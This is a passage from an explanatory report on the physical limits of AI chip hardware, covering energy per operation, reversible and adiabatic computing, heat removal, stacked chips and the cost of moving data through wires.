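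**Fragile insulators.** The insulation between wires affects speed more directly. Solid glass has a dielectric constant of 3.9, so wires separated by it have 3.9 times the capacitance they would have in a vacuum. Chipmakers lower the constant to about 2.5 by using insulators with tiny pores, which shortens the delay in the wires. The pores also reduce the stiffness to roughly a tenth of that of glass, and the material can crack when the manufacturer attaches the chip to its package. A stronger framework would allow more empty space, but the dielectric constant cannot fall below 1, so the capacitance of the wires could drop by at most another factor of 2.5.

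Manufacturers grind chips down to a few tens of micrometres before stacking them. At that thickness, silicon bends and warps easily. Copper plugs that carry signals between the layers expand with heat and press on the silicon around them. The pressure changes how nearby transistors behave, so designers leave empty space around each plug. Taller stacks also have more boundaries between layers that can fail. Material strength therefore affects the cost and reliability of stacking, one of the main ways left to increase density, but it sets no obvious maximum number of layers.

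Chipmakers strain silicon on purpose to increase the current through transistors. Stretching or squeezing a crystal changes the energies its electrons can have, and the right strain makes charges behave as if they were lighter and collide less often. Intel introduced this in its 90 nm process in 2003. In one type of transistor, it placed silicon–germanium, whose atoms are more widely spaced than silicon's, at both ends of the channel. This compressed the silicon in between and raised the current by about 25 percent. In the other type, a layer on top stretched the channel and raised the current by about 10 percent.

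Silicon in chips is strained by around 1 percent, while the strongest silicon wires withstand up to 16 percent, so silicon's theoretical strength would allow more strain. Strain helps charges move more easily, but the benefit does not keep growing in proportion, because most charges eventually settle into the states where they move most easily. In very short channels, many charges also cross without colliding, so reducing collisions helps less.

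Better mechanical properties could make electronic chips somewhat faster, mainly through more strain and insulation with more empty space, but probably by less than a factor of ten. The theoretical strength of materials is a firm limit, and small samples have already reached it. But it gives little reason to expect electronic AI hardware to stop improving, because chips have no parts that need to move and so depend little on the strength of their bonds.

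## How little energy an operation can use

Electronic chips depend little on the strength of their materials, but every operation they perform uses energy. The number of operations a chip can do each second is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power:

operations per second = operations per joule × watts.

AI developers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A data centre that supplies its chips with a gigawatt and gets 10¹³ FLOP per joule performs 10²² FLOP per second, however small or fast its transistors are.

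Much of the dispute over how far hardware can improve is therefore about the limit on FLOP per joule. Cannell estimates that present chips are one or two orders of magnitude below that limit, while Forethought expects the gap to be about six orders of magnitude.

### The limit for conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become. Their model for Epoch AI adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

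E = Q_S·N_T + C_L·L·N·V².

Here E is the energy of one operation on 4-bit numbers, Q_S is the energy one transistor uses to switch, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch. The second term is the CV² loss from charging and discharging N wires of average length L and capacitance C_L per metre.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer limit plus an allowance for reliability |
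| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier, with or without overhead |
| Capacitance of wires, C_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
| Wires per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Low-voltage research and the industry roadmap |

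The lowest number of switches per operation comes from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch each time. Real chips have much more overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare multiplier.

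At the geometric midpoint of every range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation in either direction is a factor of five, so they give a range of roughly 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

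The optimistic ends of the ranges are very optimistic. A wire length of 12.5 nm implies a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, about a twentieth of today's. Ho and colleagues think that insulation better than solid glass is unlikely to reduce the capacitance of wires by more than a factor of about four, but their range allows for ten. If capacitance stays where it is, wires shrink only as far as the roadmap projects, and the voltage is 0.6 volts, an operation that charges 300 wires uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The limit is then only about 11 times the H100's efficiency, so most of the 200-fold margin depends on much shorter wires and much lower voltages.

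Lowering the voltage is difficult for the same reason that clock rates stalled. In theory a CMOS switch can work at 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex logic could. Some researchers they cite found that energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts, because below that voltage circuits run so slowly that the energy lost to leakage outweighs the savings. Others think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

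The model also leaves out off-chip memory. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, or 500 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Chips save much of this energy by using each number many times after reading it. If arithmetic reached the limit and memory did not improve, one read would use as much energy as 23,000 operations.

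Computing still costs much more in chips than in energy. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chips were free, the same computing would still cost about one-eleventh as much. At the efficiency limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, the world's whole energy supply would allow about 10³⁵ FLOP a year, roughly ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4.

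### The limit from erasing bits

Forethought starts from the Landauer limit, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Two extra bits are a very small allowance. An 8-bit version of the multiplier that Ho and colleagues used would contain 64 AND gates and 56 adders. A conventional chip overwrites the output of each one, so it would erase well over 100 bits per operation. To erase only 10, the multiplier would have to undo its intermediate results instead of discarding them. Forethought describes its figure as a limit for irreversible computing, but reaching it would require reversible steps inside each operation.

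### The margins in late 2026

Both estimates need updating. Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, while Forethought assumed that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, without naming a chip. The H100 performs only about 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. Measured from the H100, Forethought's margin would have been 7 orders of magnitude, not 6.5.

The table uses Nvidia's final published speeds for Rubin and assumes that the chip draws about 2 kilowatts. If that power figure is off by 20 percent, the margins would change by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. The table also assumes that the number of erased bits is proportional to the width of the numbers.

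| Number format | Rubin's FLOP per joule | Margin to the CMOS limit | Margin to the limit from erasing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 × 10¹² | 150 times (2.2 orders) | 7.5 million times (6.9 orders) |
| 8-bit | 8.8 × 10¹² | 130 times (2.1 orders) | 3.4 million times (6.5 orders) |
| 4-bit | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 270 times (2.4 orders) | 3.4 million times (6.5 orders) |

Rubin is furthest from the CMOS limit with 4-bit numbers, because going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles its speed, whereas the model predicts a fourfold gain in efficiency.

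Since the H100, efficiency has risen only about 1.4-fold at 16 bits but threefold at 8 bits. Ho and colleagues cite a historical trend of GPU efficiency doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would use up a 130- to 150-fold margin in about 20 years.

Chips designed for one kind of work may do better than Rubin. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño can do more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware. That result is for a whole system answering queries, so it can't be converted directly into FLOP per joule.

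### What the industry expects

The chip industry's forecasts are much lower. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that public roadmaps project logic gates will become only about twice as efficient over the next dozen years. They attribute the small gain mainly to heat, which also stopped voltages from falling. A transistor of any size has to change the energy barrier in its channel by at least 0.36 eV per electron to pass a million times more current when on than when off.

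In an earlier talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) expected the energy of a typical logic signal to level off at about 1,250 eV around 2030. Most of that energy goes into wires, connections to other gates and larger transistors, which together raise the total to 30 to 40 times the energy of a bare transistor. They estimated that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 2 to 12 by the mid-2030s, depending on how far voltages can fall.

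Michael Frank works for Vaire Computing, a London company developing an alternative to conventional logic, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the twofold projection came from the industry itself.

A twofold gain per gate is compatible with a 200-fold gain per operation, because designers can also use fewer gates for each operation. Between 1997 and 2022, the efficiency of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold. Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of about 200 each to better devices and better architecture. If voltages fell far enough for a twelvefold gain per gate and designers removed the H100's tenfold overhead, efficiency would rise about 120-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. If gates improved only twofold, the total gain would be about 20-fold.

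### Cannell and DaemonicSigil

For 8-bit numbers, the limit from erasing bits is about 25,000 times higher than the CMOS limit. The dispute between Cannell and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, who wrote *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, is largely about this gap. They disagree about switches, wires and multiplication.

**Switches.** The chance that heat flips a bit is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. At 0.1 eV, the chance is about one in fifty. If a chip has 10 billion transistors that each switch a billion times per second, limiting it to one error a year requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 1.6 eV. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell uses about 1 eV for reliable switching, which is about 50 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues use a range whose midpoint is also about 1 eV.

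DaemonicSigil replies that a bit needs a high barrier, but the barrier's energy does not have to become heat. The bit is like a ball in one of two valleys with a hill between them. A machine could lower the hill, tip the ball gently into the valley that stands for 0, and raise the hill again. It would recover most of the energy each time it lowered the hill. Only the Landauer energy would have to become heat, even if the hill was very high during storage.

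Cannell answered that conventional computers turn all of this energy into heat, and DaemonicSigil agreed. Cannell also argued that the Landauer limit applies only to an erasure that takes unlimited time and has a 50 percent chance of error. He is right that faster erasure releases more heat, but wrong that reliability requires more heat. Frank estimates in *Reversible Computing* that a reliable erasure releases about 100 kT "unless special adiabatic bit-erasure techniques are used". So 1 eV is a good estimate for present engineering, but physics allows much less.

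**Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of pieces about 1 nm long and assumes that a signal loses between 0.1 and 1 eV in each one. Moving a bit 1 millimetre then takes about 100 femtojoules at 1 volt, or about 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts. He considers this an excellent match for real wires.

The match does not hold at low voltages. A typical wire one millimetre long has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, so CV² is 200 femtojoules at 1 volt but only 2 femtojoules at 0.1 volts, a fifth of Cannell's minimum. A 0.1-volt signal would still be easy to tell from noise, because heat causes fluctuations of only about 0.14 millivolts in that wire. Wires use as much energy as they do mainly because the transistors at their ends need higher voltages.

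As DaemonicSigil argued, thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. Cannell's remaining objections are about engineering. Optical parts are bulky because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, and he considers superconducting wires even less practical. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell attributes about 90 percent of energy use to wiring, so even wires that lost no energy would improve efficiency only tenfold, which would not close the gap.

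**Multiplication.** Cannell compares a synapse to an analog multiplier, which represents a number by an amount of charge. Random noise in a group of charges, relative to the total, shrinks only with the square root of their number, so a precision of one part in 256 (8 bits) takes about 256², or 65,536, charges. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of charges. From this he arrives at thousands of electronvolts for one multiplication.

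The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for an average synapse, which would need only 1/64 as many charges, but he argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. DaemonicSigil estimates that a digital multiplication could take as little as 0.3 eV.

Conventional chips need thousands of electronvolts per operation, whether digital or analog. The CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues works out at about 5,300 eV for an 8-bit digital operation, and Cannell's figure for an analog one is 6,000 eV. A multiplier that used just 0.3 eV would have to recover nearly all the energy in its switches and wires.

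Frank and Edwards estimate very roughly that the brain uses 29 femtojoules, or 180,000 eV, each time a synapse fires. That is 30 times Cannell's minimum, while Merkle's older estimate was 5 times the minimum. Rubin uses about 114 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation. If one firing is equivalent to one such operation, the newest chips use about four times as much energy per operation as the brain.

Cannell thinks six more orders of magnitude of improvement would be impossible without fully reversible computers, which he expects to be large, sensitive to noise and a long way off. How long his limit holds therefore depends on whether anyone can build one.

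### How a reversible chip saves energy

When a conventional gate switches to 1, it connects its output to a supply with a fixed voltage V. The supply provides energy CV², where C is the output's capacitance, but the output stores only half of it. The other half heats the circuit, whatever the circuit's resistance. When the output returns to 0, the stored half also becomes heat.

Charging slowly avoids most of this loss. If the supply voltage rises steadily from 0 to V over a time t, the current is CV/t. The heat released in a resistance R is the square of the current times Rt:

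(CV/t)² × Rt = CV² × RC/t.

Lowering the voltage again releases the same amount, so a full cycle loses 2CV² × RC/t. Yin, Dai and colleagues use this formula in *High-Performance Low-Power Adiabatic Systolic Array Design in Advanced FinFET Nodes* (2026) and note that RC is now on the order of picoseconds. With an RC of 1 picosecond and a rise time of 100 picoseconds, a cycle loses 2 percent of CV². Engineers call this gradual raising and lowering of the voltage adiabatic switching.

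The energy that does not become heat has to go somewhere. In an adiabatic chip, the supply voltage rises and falls like a pendulum as energy passes back and forth between the circuit and a resonator, usually an inductor (a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field). Each gate goes through four phases:

1. The supply voltage rises, and the gate charges its output according to its inputs.
2. The voltage stays high while the next gate reads the output.
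3. The voltage falls, and the charge flows back to the resonator.
4. The voltage stays low while the inputs change.

In the third phase, the charge needs a conducting path back to the supply. Transistors open that path only if the circuit still has the information that determined the output. If the circuit has overwritten that information, the charge cannot return gradually and its energy becomes heat. *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool for adiabatic circuits, therefore treats each irreversible step as dissipating a full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit.

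An ordinary AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit only when both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0.

Keeping every input would soon fill the memory, so Landauer concluded that reversible computing was a dead end. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution his colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs it backward to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This takes about twice as long, though Bennett later found ways to trade time against memory.

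### Trading speed for energy

The energy an adiabatic circuit loses per operation is proportional to its clock rate. Halving the clock rate therefore halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, which cuts the chip's power to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that this makes reversible computing interesting, because two chips at half speed use half the power of one at full speed to do the same work. AI suits this approach because its calculations divide easily among many chips.

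At present prices, replacing one chip with two reversible chips running at half speed would lose money. An H100 and its electricity cost $33,000 over five years. If each reversible chip cost as much as an H100, the pair would cost $60,000 plus $1,500 for electricity. The trade makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or a company cannot get enough power.

Leakage limits how far slowing down can help. A slower operation loses less energy in resistance but leaks for longer, so its total energy is

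E = a/t + bt,

where a and b depend on the circuit. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal, at 2√(ab). Running any slower wastes energy.

Faster transistors have a smaller RC, which lowers the resistive loss. Yin and colleagues point out that transistors kept getting faster after clock rates stalled, so adiabatic circuits can now run at about the same clock rate as conventional ones. An adiabatic chip could therefore save energy by using transistor speed that a conventional chip can't use because of heat.

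### The extra parts

Adiabatic circuits need more wires and gates than conventional ones. In the design by Yin and colleagues, each signal travels on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, and extra buffers keep the signals in step with the four phases. A small array of four multipliers contains about 2,550 buffers. The generator that supplies the rising and falling voltage is about 60 percent efficient.

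These overheads cancel much of the saving. In simulations at 1 GHz, the array used up to 42 percent less power than a conventional version, or 36 percent less with the supporting circuits included. Adiabatic gates charge and discharge in every cycle, whereas only a fraction of conventional gates switch, so adiabatic logic must use less energy per switch just to match conventional logic. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found savings of up to about fivefold for the same type of logic, but at lower frequencies and in simulations of much smaller circuits.

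The resonator may be the hardest part to build. Its quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. A resonator with a Q of 10 loses nearly half its energy in each cycle, while one with a Q of 3,000 loses 0.2 percent. Frank and Edwards report a Q of 3,000 for a simulated resonator with a simple load.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, identifies inductor losses as the main obstacle to commercial use of reversible chips. A reversible chip draws in about as much power as a conventional one, because it has to charge similar wires and gates. But most of that power flows back out, so the inductors have to handle all of it at gigahertz rates. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store energy in the motion of their electrons and take up less space. One layer of these inductors would be enough for a small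 cryogenic control chip, but converting a chip like Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

If all of these parts worked well, the gains could be large. Frank and Edwards modelled future transistors and found that adiabatic switching could make logic up to about 400 times more efficient, not counting the extra gates that reversible logic needs. The largest gains came from chips running so slowly that each gave off only a hundredth of a watt. Replacing a conventional chip that draws 1 kilowatt would take about 250 of these chips, which together would draw 2.5 watts.

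### Measured results

Most of these savings are estimates from models, and working chips have saved much less. According to DeBenedictis, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

Superconducting devices come much closer to the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a device that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip a bit at −269 °C, though it is a single memory bit, not a processor. The minimum at that temperature is about 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat from the device, which cancels the advantage of the lower minimum, and real refrigerators need several times more. Frank notes that the Landauer limit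 depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up, such as the Earth's atmosphere.

Vaire has the best measured results for ordinary silicon. Its Ice River chip puts reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. DeBenedictis told the magazine that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, though he and other engineers expect the remaining work to be difficult.

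Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives results for two parts of the Ice River chip, which Vaire made in an older 22 nm process and ran at 500 MHz. A conventional circuit would have used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River to drive a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to run an adder, so the adder used 29 percent less energy than its conventional equivalent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

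Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had focused mostly on the resonator and would concentrate on logic in its second chip, aiming to compete on performance, power and area. Vaire's website lists articles up to September 2026 but no measurements from that second chip. The adder's gain of 1.41 times is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, compared with the 4.4 orders between the CMOS limit and Forethought's limit.

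## Whether small size, high speed and dense packing can be had together

Each of the margins in size, speed and energy use is calculated for an otherwise unchanged chip, so multiplying them gives a misleading total. Every operation releases heat, and a chip with more or faster switches performs more operations in the same area.

### The smallest and fastest switches at full density

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, worked out what would happen if a chip reached the limits on size, speed and energy at the same time. Kumar repeats the calculation with every number filled in:

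1. Each switch uses the Landauer energy, E = kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.
2. The uncertainty principle for position and momentum gives a smallest width of x = ħ/√(2mE), where m is the mass of the electron. This is 1.5 nm.
3. If the switches sit edge to edge, 1/x² or 4.7 × 10¹³ of them fit on a square centimetre, about 1,500 times as many as in TSMC's N2 process.
4. The version for energy and time gives a shortest switching time of t = ħ/E, or 0.04 picoseconds.
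5. The heat from each unit of area is the energy of one switch, times the number of switches, divided by the switching time: E/(x²t).

The result is 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 watts per square centimetre at the surface of the Sun. In *Nanoelectronic Scaling Tradeoffs*, a talk on the same work, Zhirnov (2003) says such a circuit "would vaporize when it is turned on". He also calculates that a chip giving off 10 megawatts would need a square cooling surface 141 metres on each side to shed its heat into still air.

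Using more energy per switch makes the problem much worse. Substituting the formulas for x and t into the last step gives

P = 2mE³/ħ³,

so doubling the energy makes the switches smaller and faster but raises the heat eightfold. Real switches do need more energy, because a barrier of kT ln 2 is so low that heat carries the electron over it half the time. At 1 eV, a reasonable figure for reliable switching, even switches that kept the same size and speed would release about 200 megawatts per square centimetre. Tunnelling adds to the minimum as well. By Zhirnov and colleagues' formula it raises the energy by about a quarter for a barrier 1 nm wide and doubles it at 0.5 nm.

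The calculation assumes that every switch flips as often as it can. In real chips only a fraction of them do, but if 5 percent were active, the chip would still give off about 30 times as much heat per square centimetre as the Sun's surface. *Electron Spin for Classical Information Processing* (2009) reaches a similar figure from much slower, less efficient switches. It takes the switching energy of a Pentium 4 transistor, a density of 10¹³ transistors per square centimetre, a 10 GHz clock and 5 percent activity, and gets 2 megawatts per square centimetre.

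Markov points out that the argument applies to switches that represent a bit by electric charge, and that designers could use electron spin, light or superconducting currents instead. Flipping a spin takes only about 0.00017 eV in a strong magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, but Zhirnov replies that room-temperature heat would then flip the spin by itself with a probability of 99 percent. The width of 1.5 nm is easier to avoid. *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (Lent, Liu and Timler, 2004) studies cells that store a bit in the arrangement of charge among quantum dots, and describes work on single-molecule versions that are smaller than this and can operate at room temperature. Smaller cells do not remove the heat problem unless each also releases much less energy.

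Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that chipmakers would soon have to choose between density and speed. Chipmakers have since chosen density, which has kept rising while clock rates have hardly moved. Zhirnov put the best size for an electronic switch at 5 to 50 nm, and today's 12 nm gates are within that range.

### How much heat a chip can shed

Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. SemiAnalysis describes it as two pieces of silicon, each as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, about 8.6 square centimetres. If all the heat came from these two pieces, they would average about 135 watts per square centimetre. Some of it comes from the memory, so the true average is lower, although the busiest spots are hotter.

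Cooling equipment for data centres can already remove more heat than Rubin produces. HRL, a research laboratory in California, has tested a cooling block that can take 3 kilowatts from a 7.5-square-centimetre chip, or 400 watts per square centimetre. CoolIT Systems (2026) announced a cold plate (a liquid-cooled metal block that sits on the chip) rated at 15 kilowatts, more than six times Rubin's power.

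Laboratory records for heat removal come from coolers with channels cut into the silicon and fed through many inlets, so that the coolant travels only a short way before it leaves. A cooler of this kind at KAIST, a South Korean university, removed 1,180 watts per square centimetre while the chip warmed by no more than 60 °C, according to *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics with a coefficient of performance* (2026). The heat it removed was 106,000 times the energy its pumps used. The same design can remove more than 2,000 watts per square centimetre with plain water, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Energy efficient liquid cooling for advanced semiconductor packaging*.

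*Next-Gen Cooling* (Babar, 2025) reports the highest rate of heat removal from a chip, 3,000 watts per square centimetre, which a team at Peking University achieved with 0.9 watts of pumping power. Another team there used a boiling liquid that does not conduct electricity, so a leak cannot cause a short circuit. This method removed 1,570 watts per square centimetre, but the chip warmed by nearly 130 °C, and *Чипы научились охлаждать кипящим диэлектриком* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tried the design on a commercial processor.

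Estimates of the limit on cooling have been too low before. In 2003 Zhirnov and colleagues cited 1,000 watts per square centimetre as the ultimate limit for cooling silicon with a flowing liquid, and the Peking University record is three times that. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers (JSME, 2016) puts the limit for boiling water forced through channels at about 20,000. In fusion research, Horacek describes a water-cooled heat shield that withstood 7,300 watts per square centimetre for 20 minutes and up to 13,000 for one minute. However, a heat shield can run far hotter than a silicon circuit, for which Zhirnov and colleagues put the maximum temperature at about 125 °C.

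| Heat source or cooling method | Watts per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| Rubin GPU, average | about 135 |
| HRL's data-centre cooling block | 400 |
| Best cooling of a chip-sized heat source | 3,000 |
| Surface of the Sun | 6,000 |
| Estimated limit for boiling water | 20,000 |
| Smallest and fastest switches at full density | 3,700,000 |

With the best demonstrated cooling, AI chips could give off about 22 times as much heat as Rubin does. The switches in the 2003 calculation would need cooling 1,200 times better than that.

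### A brain that runs a million times faster

Heat also limits how much faster a machine can run with the same parts. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell imagines an artificial brain that uses 10 watts when it runs at a biological brain's pace of about a thousand steps per second. If each operation uses the same energy at any speed, power rises in proportion to the clock rate. Cannell assumes the heat leaves through a surface of 100 square centimetres.

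| Steps per second | Power | Heat per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 watts | 0.1 watts |
| 1 million | 10 kilowatts | 100 watts |
| 1 billion | 10 megawatts | 100,000 watts |

The middle row is similar to a current GPU. The bottom row is far beyond what any cooling system can handle. A smooth one-litre sphere, about the volume of a brain, has nearly five times the surface area Cannell assumes, but it would still have to shed about 20,000 watts per square centimetre.

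The energy assumption in the bottom row is also optimistic. Cannell estimates that circuits running at the brain's voltage, about 0.07 volts, could perform millions of steps per second, so reaching a billion steps per second would take a higher voltage and more energy per operation.

But a machine that thinks a million times faster than a brain could be larger than a brain. It would draw ten megawatts, about as much as 4,300 Rubin GPUs. At 400 watts per square centimetre, it would need 2.5 square metres of chips, which would fit on ten boards half a metre square. Light crosses such a board in 1.7 nanoseconds, a little under two steps at a billion steps per second. The brain's fastest signals take a similar number of steps to cross the brain, travelling about 10 centimetres per step. Spreading the machine out would lengthen its wires, which adds to the power, and signals in real wires travel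 more slowly than light. Cannell's example therefore gives a strong reason why a very fast brain-like machine would be large and use a lot of power, but it does not rule the machine out.

### Why heat favours surfaces over volumes

A computer's parts can fill its volume, but their heat has to leave through its surface. If a spherical computer is made ten times wider, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface grows only a hundredfold. Fins or a wrinkled surface help pass heat to the coolant, but the heat must still cross an imaginary smooth boundary around the whole machine.

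*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) derives a limit on computing speed from heat removal. In an irreversible computer, each operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat. If each square centimetre of surface can pass only a limited amount of heat per second, the maximum number of operations per second is proportional to the surface area. Beyond a certain size, filling the interior with more logic does not increase this maximum, although the interior can still hold memory, which releases little heat while idle.

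A reversible computer does better because it can save energy by running more slowly. Suppose its volume V is full of switches that each run at a rate f, and each operation releases heat in proportion to f, as in the adiabatic circuits that Vaire builds. The total heat is then proportional to Vf². Since it cannot exceed an amount proportional to A, the fastest possible rate for each switch is proportional to √(A/V). Multiplying by the number of switches gives a total of

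V × √(A/V) = √(AV).

| Kind of computer | Operations per second grow with | Gain when the machine is ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | surface area | 100 times |
| Reversible | √(surface area × volume) | 316 times |
| Reversible, at absolute zero | volume | 1,000 times |

Michael Frank had earlier found the result in the middle row, and Earley proved that no design can beat it above absolute zero. One idea for reaching the bottom row was a computer made of frictionless colliding balls, which would need no power once moving. But Charles Bennett calculated that even tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions, and correcting the errors would release heat.

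The advantage of reversible computing grows only with the square root of the machine's width, and each switch slows down as the machine gets larger. In a machine ten times wider, each switch runs about a third as fast. The extra computing therefore helps with work that many units can share, but calculations whose steps must run in order take about three times as long.

These laws describe how computing grows with size, but not the size at which the surface becomes a constraint. Present data centres are far from that size. Water that enters through an opening of one square metre at one metre per second and warms by 40 °C carries away 167 megawatts of heat, enough to cool about 70,000 Rubin GPUs. The constraint is much closer inside a chip, where heat must pass through solid material to get from the transistors to the water.

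### Heat in stacked chips

When manufacturers stack layers of logic, the heat from all of them leaves through the same area. If every layer gave off as much heat as Rubin, HRL's cooling block could cool two layers, and the best laboratory cooler could cool 22. A hundred layers would release 13,500 watts per square centimetre.

Cooling the outside is not enough, since heat from the far side of the stack has to pass through all the layers in between. For a stack with evenly spread heat that leaves through one face, the temperature difference between the two faces is

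ΔT = qh/2k,

where q is the heat leaving each unit of area, h is the thickness and k is the heat conductivity. A stack 0.1 millimetres thick that gave off 3,000 watts per square centimetre would be only about 10 °C hotter on the far side if it were solid silicon. Real stacks contain insulation between the wires, and glass conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon. If the stack as a whole conducted a tenth as well as silicon, the difference would be 100 °C, too much for the circuits farthest from the coolant. Engineers can run cooling channels between the layers, but the channels take up room and push the layers apart.

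Heat therefore limits how much of the possible increase in density is usable. A chip with 100 layers of transistors, each 5 nm wide, could have about 13,000 times as many transistors as today's. Silicon circuits might also run 15 times faster. Together, these gains would give about 200,000 times as many operations per second from each square centimetre. At Rubin's energy per operation, each square centimetre would release 26 megawatts of heat.

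Cooling permits a much smaller gain. Operations per second from each square centimetre equal operations per joule multiplied by watts per square centimetre. Rubin is about 150 times less efficient than the CMOS limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, and cooling could improve by a factor of 22. Together, these improvements allow a gain of about 3,300 times, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. Designers could reach that gain with various combinations of smaller, faster and more numerous transistors, but they could not exceed it.

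The conflict would disappear if each operation used little enough energy. Forethought's limit for 8-bit numbers is 3.4 million times more efficient than Rubin. At that limit, the same 200,000-fold increase in computing would release only about 8 watts per square centimetre. Dense, fast hardware is therefore possible in principle, if someone finds a way to recover nearly all the energy in each switch without slowing the switch down.

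Until then, layers of memory are easier to add than layers of logic because memory is mostly idle. Memory layers also bring data closer to the processor, which saves energy.

### The cost of moving data

Dettmers bases part of his case against further hardware progress on the difficulty of moving data. He argues that smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but that "movement scales quadratically with distance", so memory becomes the bottleneck. Whether the quadratic claim is right depends on which quantity he means.

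The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the charge that has to pass through it. A review from the US National Academies gives a wire's response time as its resistance per unit of length, times its capacitance per unit of length, times the square of its length. The delay is roughly half this product. In a copper wire about 160 nm wide, with 1,000 ohms of resistance and 0.2 picofarads of capacitance per millimetre, a signal therefore needs about 100 picoseconds to travel 1 millimetre but 10,000 picoseconds to travel 10.

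Designers divide long wires into short pieces with a repeater, a small amplifier, between them, so that delay grows in proportion to the wire's length rather than to the square of its length. Ten 1-millimetre pieces at 100 picoseconds each take a little over 1,000 picoseconds, including the delay of the repeaters. But this design needs many repeaters. Markov reported in 2014 that they made up 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips.

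**Energy.** A wire's capacitance, and with it the energy of each signal, grows in proportion to its length, not to the square.

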